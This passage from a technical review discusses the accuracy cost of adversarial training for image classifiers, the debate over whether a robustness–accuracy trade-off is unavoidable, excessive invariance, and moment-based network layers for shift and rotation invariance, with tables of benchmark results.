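Learned features can also become worse at telling images apart as they become more stable. Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of training in *VanillaBench* for all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard as of July 2026. For 184 of them, he found a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with the same or a similar architecture. One of the datasets, CIFAR-100, has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

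| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Mean loss, exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
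| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

About half the matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares a WideResNet with 70 layers to one with 40. The exact matches show similar results, although two of the rows have only nine or ten of them. The baselines also come from separate papers and software projects, with different training procedures. Some robust models, including 26.5% of those in the first row, used extra training images, so the table may understate how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

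The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L-infinity budget, a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, so an attacker can cause errors on about a fifth of the images the model normally gets right. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5% on clean images. On ImageNet, the most robust model scores 78.8% on clean images and 62.12% under attack at 4/255.

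Bunzel reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these top scores were already about two years old. Some of the paper's chart captions contradict its tables, for instance by putting every CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy. The tables are more credible because they match the scores given for individual models.

### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some kinds of data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

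- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d further features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature predicts the class barely better than a coin toss, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of this average gives the right class more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁.

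An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and a classifier that uses only their average is right less than 1% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to turn x₁ from +1 into −1.

The conflict arises when x₁ indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. Without an attack, 5% of the examples in class −1 look like this, because x₁ is wrong. Under attack, 95% of the examples in class +1 look like this too. The classifier cannot distinguish the two groups, so it must give them the same label. Choosing −1 improves clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 19 times as much (95/5 = 19).

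The theorem makes this exact. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₁ can have 95% accuracy, both clean and robust. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities.

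For photographs, the crucial assumption is that p is below 1, meaning that the stable features sometimes indicate the wrong class. If p were 1, a classifier using x₁ alone would have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, but a trade-off also requires those patterns to contain information that the stable features lack.

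People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise objects accurately despite small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a robust classifier with perfect accuracy exists, current networks may still rely on brittle features, and so lose accuracy when robust training removes those features.

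### The argument that it reflects data and method

The opposing view is that an accurate, robust classifier exists but current training does not find it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) compares the clean error of ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of labelled data. The gap in error shrank as the data increased, which suggests it might disappear with unlimited data.

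Correctly labelled extra examples can make a classifier or predictor worse when data are scarce. Suppose that the right answer always equals x₁, and that a second feature, x₂, is irrelevant but typically ten times as large. A program chooses the smallest weights that fit its examples. With no examples, it gives both features a weight of 0, so its typical error is the size of x₁. After one correct example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the answer 1, it gives both features a weight of 0.5, and the weight on x₂ raises the typical error about fivefold. A second example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the answer 1, corrects both weights. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, so it could do similar harm until there are enough data.

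Tsipras and colleagues found a different trend. When they trained on only a few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. With more images, the robust networks became less accurate than the standard ones. Both results can hold if the accuracy gap first opens and later narrows as training data grows, but neither experiment can show what happens with unlimited data.

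Zhang, Xing and colleagues offer a way to separate the two kinds of error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across a class boundary. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, these are 6.4% and about 18.3%. The TRADES training method penalises both, with an adjustable weight that lets engineers prioritise one over the other. Having such a weight does not prove that lowering one error must raise the other, since both could be zero if every pair of classes were far enough apart.

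Results since 2017 show that much of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. At the same perturbation budget, the leading model has about 6 points more clean accuracy and 31 points more robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. These gains do not rule out an unavoidable trade-off at higher accuracies, where the theorem's bound becomes strict.

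### When a robust model ignores a real change

A network can also become too stable. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes errors in which the content of an image changes but the network's answer does not, the reverse of the usual adversarial attack. It proposes using invertible networks, whose outputs contain enough information to recover the whole input, and a training objective that provably reduces the problem.

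In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that classifiers trained to withstand perturbations within a norm budget were more vulnerable to these changes of content than undefended classifiers.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that each image has a smallest perturbation that changes what a person sees. If the training budget, the largest perturbation the network is trained to ignore, exceeds this size, a perfectly robust network must misclassify the changed image. If the budget is smaller, the network may still fail under larger changes that people would consider harmless. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust network still classifies it as a 3.

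Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits. For each digit, a program searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then used the difference between the two images to alter the original within the limit on perturbation size. The researchers also made some of the altered images by hand. They counted a change as successful if about 70% or more of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

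| L-infinity budget | Label changed, images made by the program | Label changed, images made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network was certified to have 87% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 60% of the images made by the program and 12% of those made by hand. People kept the original label for 63% and 12% of these images respectively, so a network that never changed its answer would have scored about the same. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that label no longer fitted.

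A simple program can have the same fault. If digits are pure black and white, rounding each pixel to the nearer color prevents any change of up to 0.4 from affecting a classifier. But rounding would also erase a new digit drawn faintly in dark grey. The standard test would miss this problem because it contains no such drawings. Tramèr and colleagues call features like this overly robust, meaning that they predict the labels in the dataset but not in the wider task that the dataset represents.

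A budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, so the MNIST rates do not apply directly to CIFAR-10 models. Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to appear on harder tasks once networks became robust enough. The altered picture of a house in the first section, which people also saw as a road, shows that the problem can arise at the usual budget.

A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. It would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so copying the label of the nearest known example would classify a new image correctly.

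### Learned geometric moments

Some researchers build moments into networks, hoping to combine the geometric properties of moments with the discriminability of learned features. Singh, Shukla and Turaga replace the fixed powers of the coordinates with weights that the network learns. For each channel c, their deep geometric moment is

m_c = (1/N²) Σ g_c(x, y) f_c(x, y)

where N is the width of the feature map. A ResNet computes the image features f_c, and a small second network turns the coordinates x and y into the weights g_c. At later levels, the model uses the moments it has already computed to shift, rotate or stretch the coordinate grid, then calculates new weights and moments. It does not shrink its feature maps, so it avoids one source of sensitivity to shifts.

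With a ResNet-18 as the feature extractor, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 77.35% to 80.60%. On ImageNet, a version based on ResNet-50 scored 77.06%, compared with 76.92% for the standard network. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 74.97% to 71.74%. But it needed about four times as much computation, largely because it kept the feature maps at full size.

Learning the weights removes the exact invariance of classical moments. When Singh and colleagues rotated CIFAR-100 images by up to 90° in either direction, the ResNet-18 version's lead over the standard network shrank from 3.3 points to 0.8 (73.45% against 72.65%). When they also changed the images' size and position, the lead was 2.0 points.

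The tests did not include perturbations chosen by an attacker. A ResNet computes the features and the model then averages them, so an attacker could look for a perturbation that moves many features in the direction of their weights.

### Moments as a way to downsample

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, published in March 2026, uses fixed moments in place of pooling. Its method, Gaussian-Hermite sampling, finds the largest value in a feature map and centres the moment weights there. It then computes the moments and rebuilds a smaller map from the lower orders. Leaving out the higher orders removes fine detail, which reduces aliasing.

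When the feature map shifts, its largest value and the weights shift with it, so each value keeps the same weight. This proof of shift invariance assumes that the largest value is unique and that the shift is circular, so it does not cover real camera movements.

In ten training runs on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with this method always predicted the same class after a shift, while the original network did so 90.88% of the time. Clean accuracy rose from 91.96% to 95.54%. Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling was also fully consistent and reached 94.48%. The accuracy advantage over adaptive sampling was smaller in two of the other three ResNets, and in ResNet-20 adaptive sampling was slightly more accurate. The new method took about ten times as long as max pooling.

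A network can be consistent without being accurate. On vertically flipped photographs, the network's predictions still stayed the same after every shift, but only 49.68% of them were correct.

The experiments included flips and erased patches, but no deliberately chosen perturbations. The choice of centre may be a weakness. If the two largest values in a feature map are 0.900 and 0.899, a change of just over 0.001 can move the centre from one to the other, perhaps across the whole map. Later layers may undo part of the effect because they are also invariant to shifts, but the proof does not guarantee this.

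### Rotation-invariant moment layers

Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, use moments to make a CNN invariant to the shifts and rotations of a plane, which together are called SE(2). At every position, their layer computes moments m_k of the surrounding patch, using weights that repeat k times around a circle. As with Zernike moments, rotating the patch by an angle α changes the phase θ_k of each moment by kα but leaves its magnitude unchanged.

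To recover some of the information that magnitudes discard, the layer also computes

σ(|m₁|, |m_k|) · cos(θ_k − kθ₁)

Rotating the patch by 30° adds 30° to θ₁ and 90° to θ₃, so θ₃ − 3θ₁ stays the same. The factor σ depends on the two magnitudes and reduces the influence of moments close to zero. None of these numbers changes when the patch rotates, so ordinary network layers can then process them.

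Karella and colleagues prove that a larger set of such numbers, comparing every pair of moments, keeps all the information up to the chosen order except the rotation. The practical layer discards more because it compares phases only with θ₁ and keeps only the cosine. For example, it gives the same values for a patch and its mirror image.

They compared the layers with an established rotation-equivariant CNN, in which features turn along with the image, and with an ordinary ResNet of similar size:

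| Images | Moment layers | Equivariant CNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, upright in training and rotated in testing | 99.42% | 97.20% | 46.28% |
| Digits, rotated in both | 99.08% | 98.82% | 98.55% |
| Satellite photographs, 45 types of scene | 85.77% | 84.02% | 84.32% |
| Galaxies | 83.30% | 84.39% | 82.01% |
| Tissue under a microscope | 92.30% | 91.58% | 91.36% |

Built-in invariance helped most when the training images did not include the rotations in the test. When the training images included them, the ResNet performed nearly as well. The moment networks were also smaller than the equivariant ones, and their class scores changed less under rotation. For the satellite photographs, the average distance between the scores for an upright and a rotated image was 1.66 for the moment network and 5.13 for the equivariant CNN.

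The layer is unreliable when m₁ is close to zero, because the phase of m₁ is then unstable. If m₁ has a magnitude of 0.01, a change of 0.02 can reverse its direction, which adds 180° to θ₁ and flips the sign of cos(θ₃ − 3θ₁). The factor σ limits the effect by making the whole term small. In an artificial task with symmetrical patterns, where m₁ vanished, the layer did no better than guessing, but a version that could use other moments as the reference reached about 99% accuracy. Karella and colleagues found that such cases were extremely rare inside their image networks.

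They tested consistency under rotation but not under adversarial perturbations. The rotation results don't establish adversarial robustness, since Singla and colleagues found that exact shift invariance can make a network either more or less robust, depending on the data. The moment layers have usable gradients, so researchers could attack them with the standard AutoAttack and compare their robustness with that of a ResNet of equal clean accuracy.
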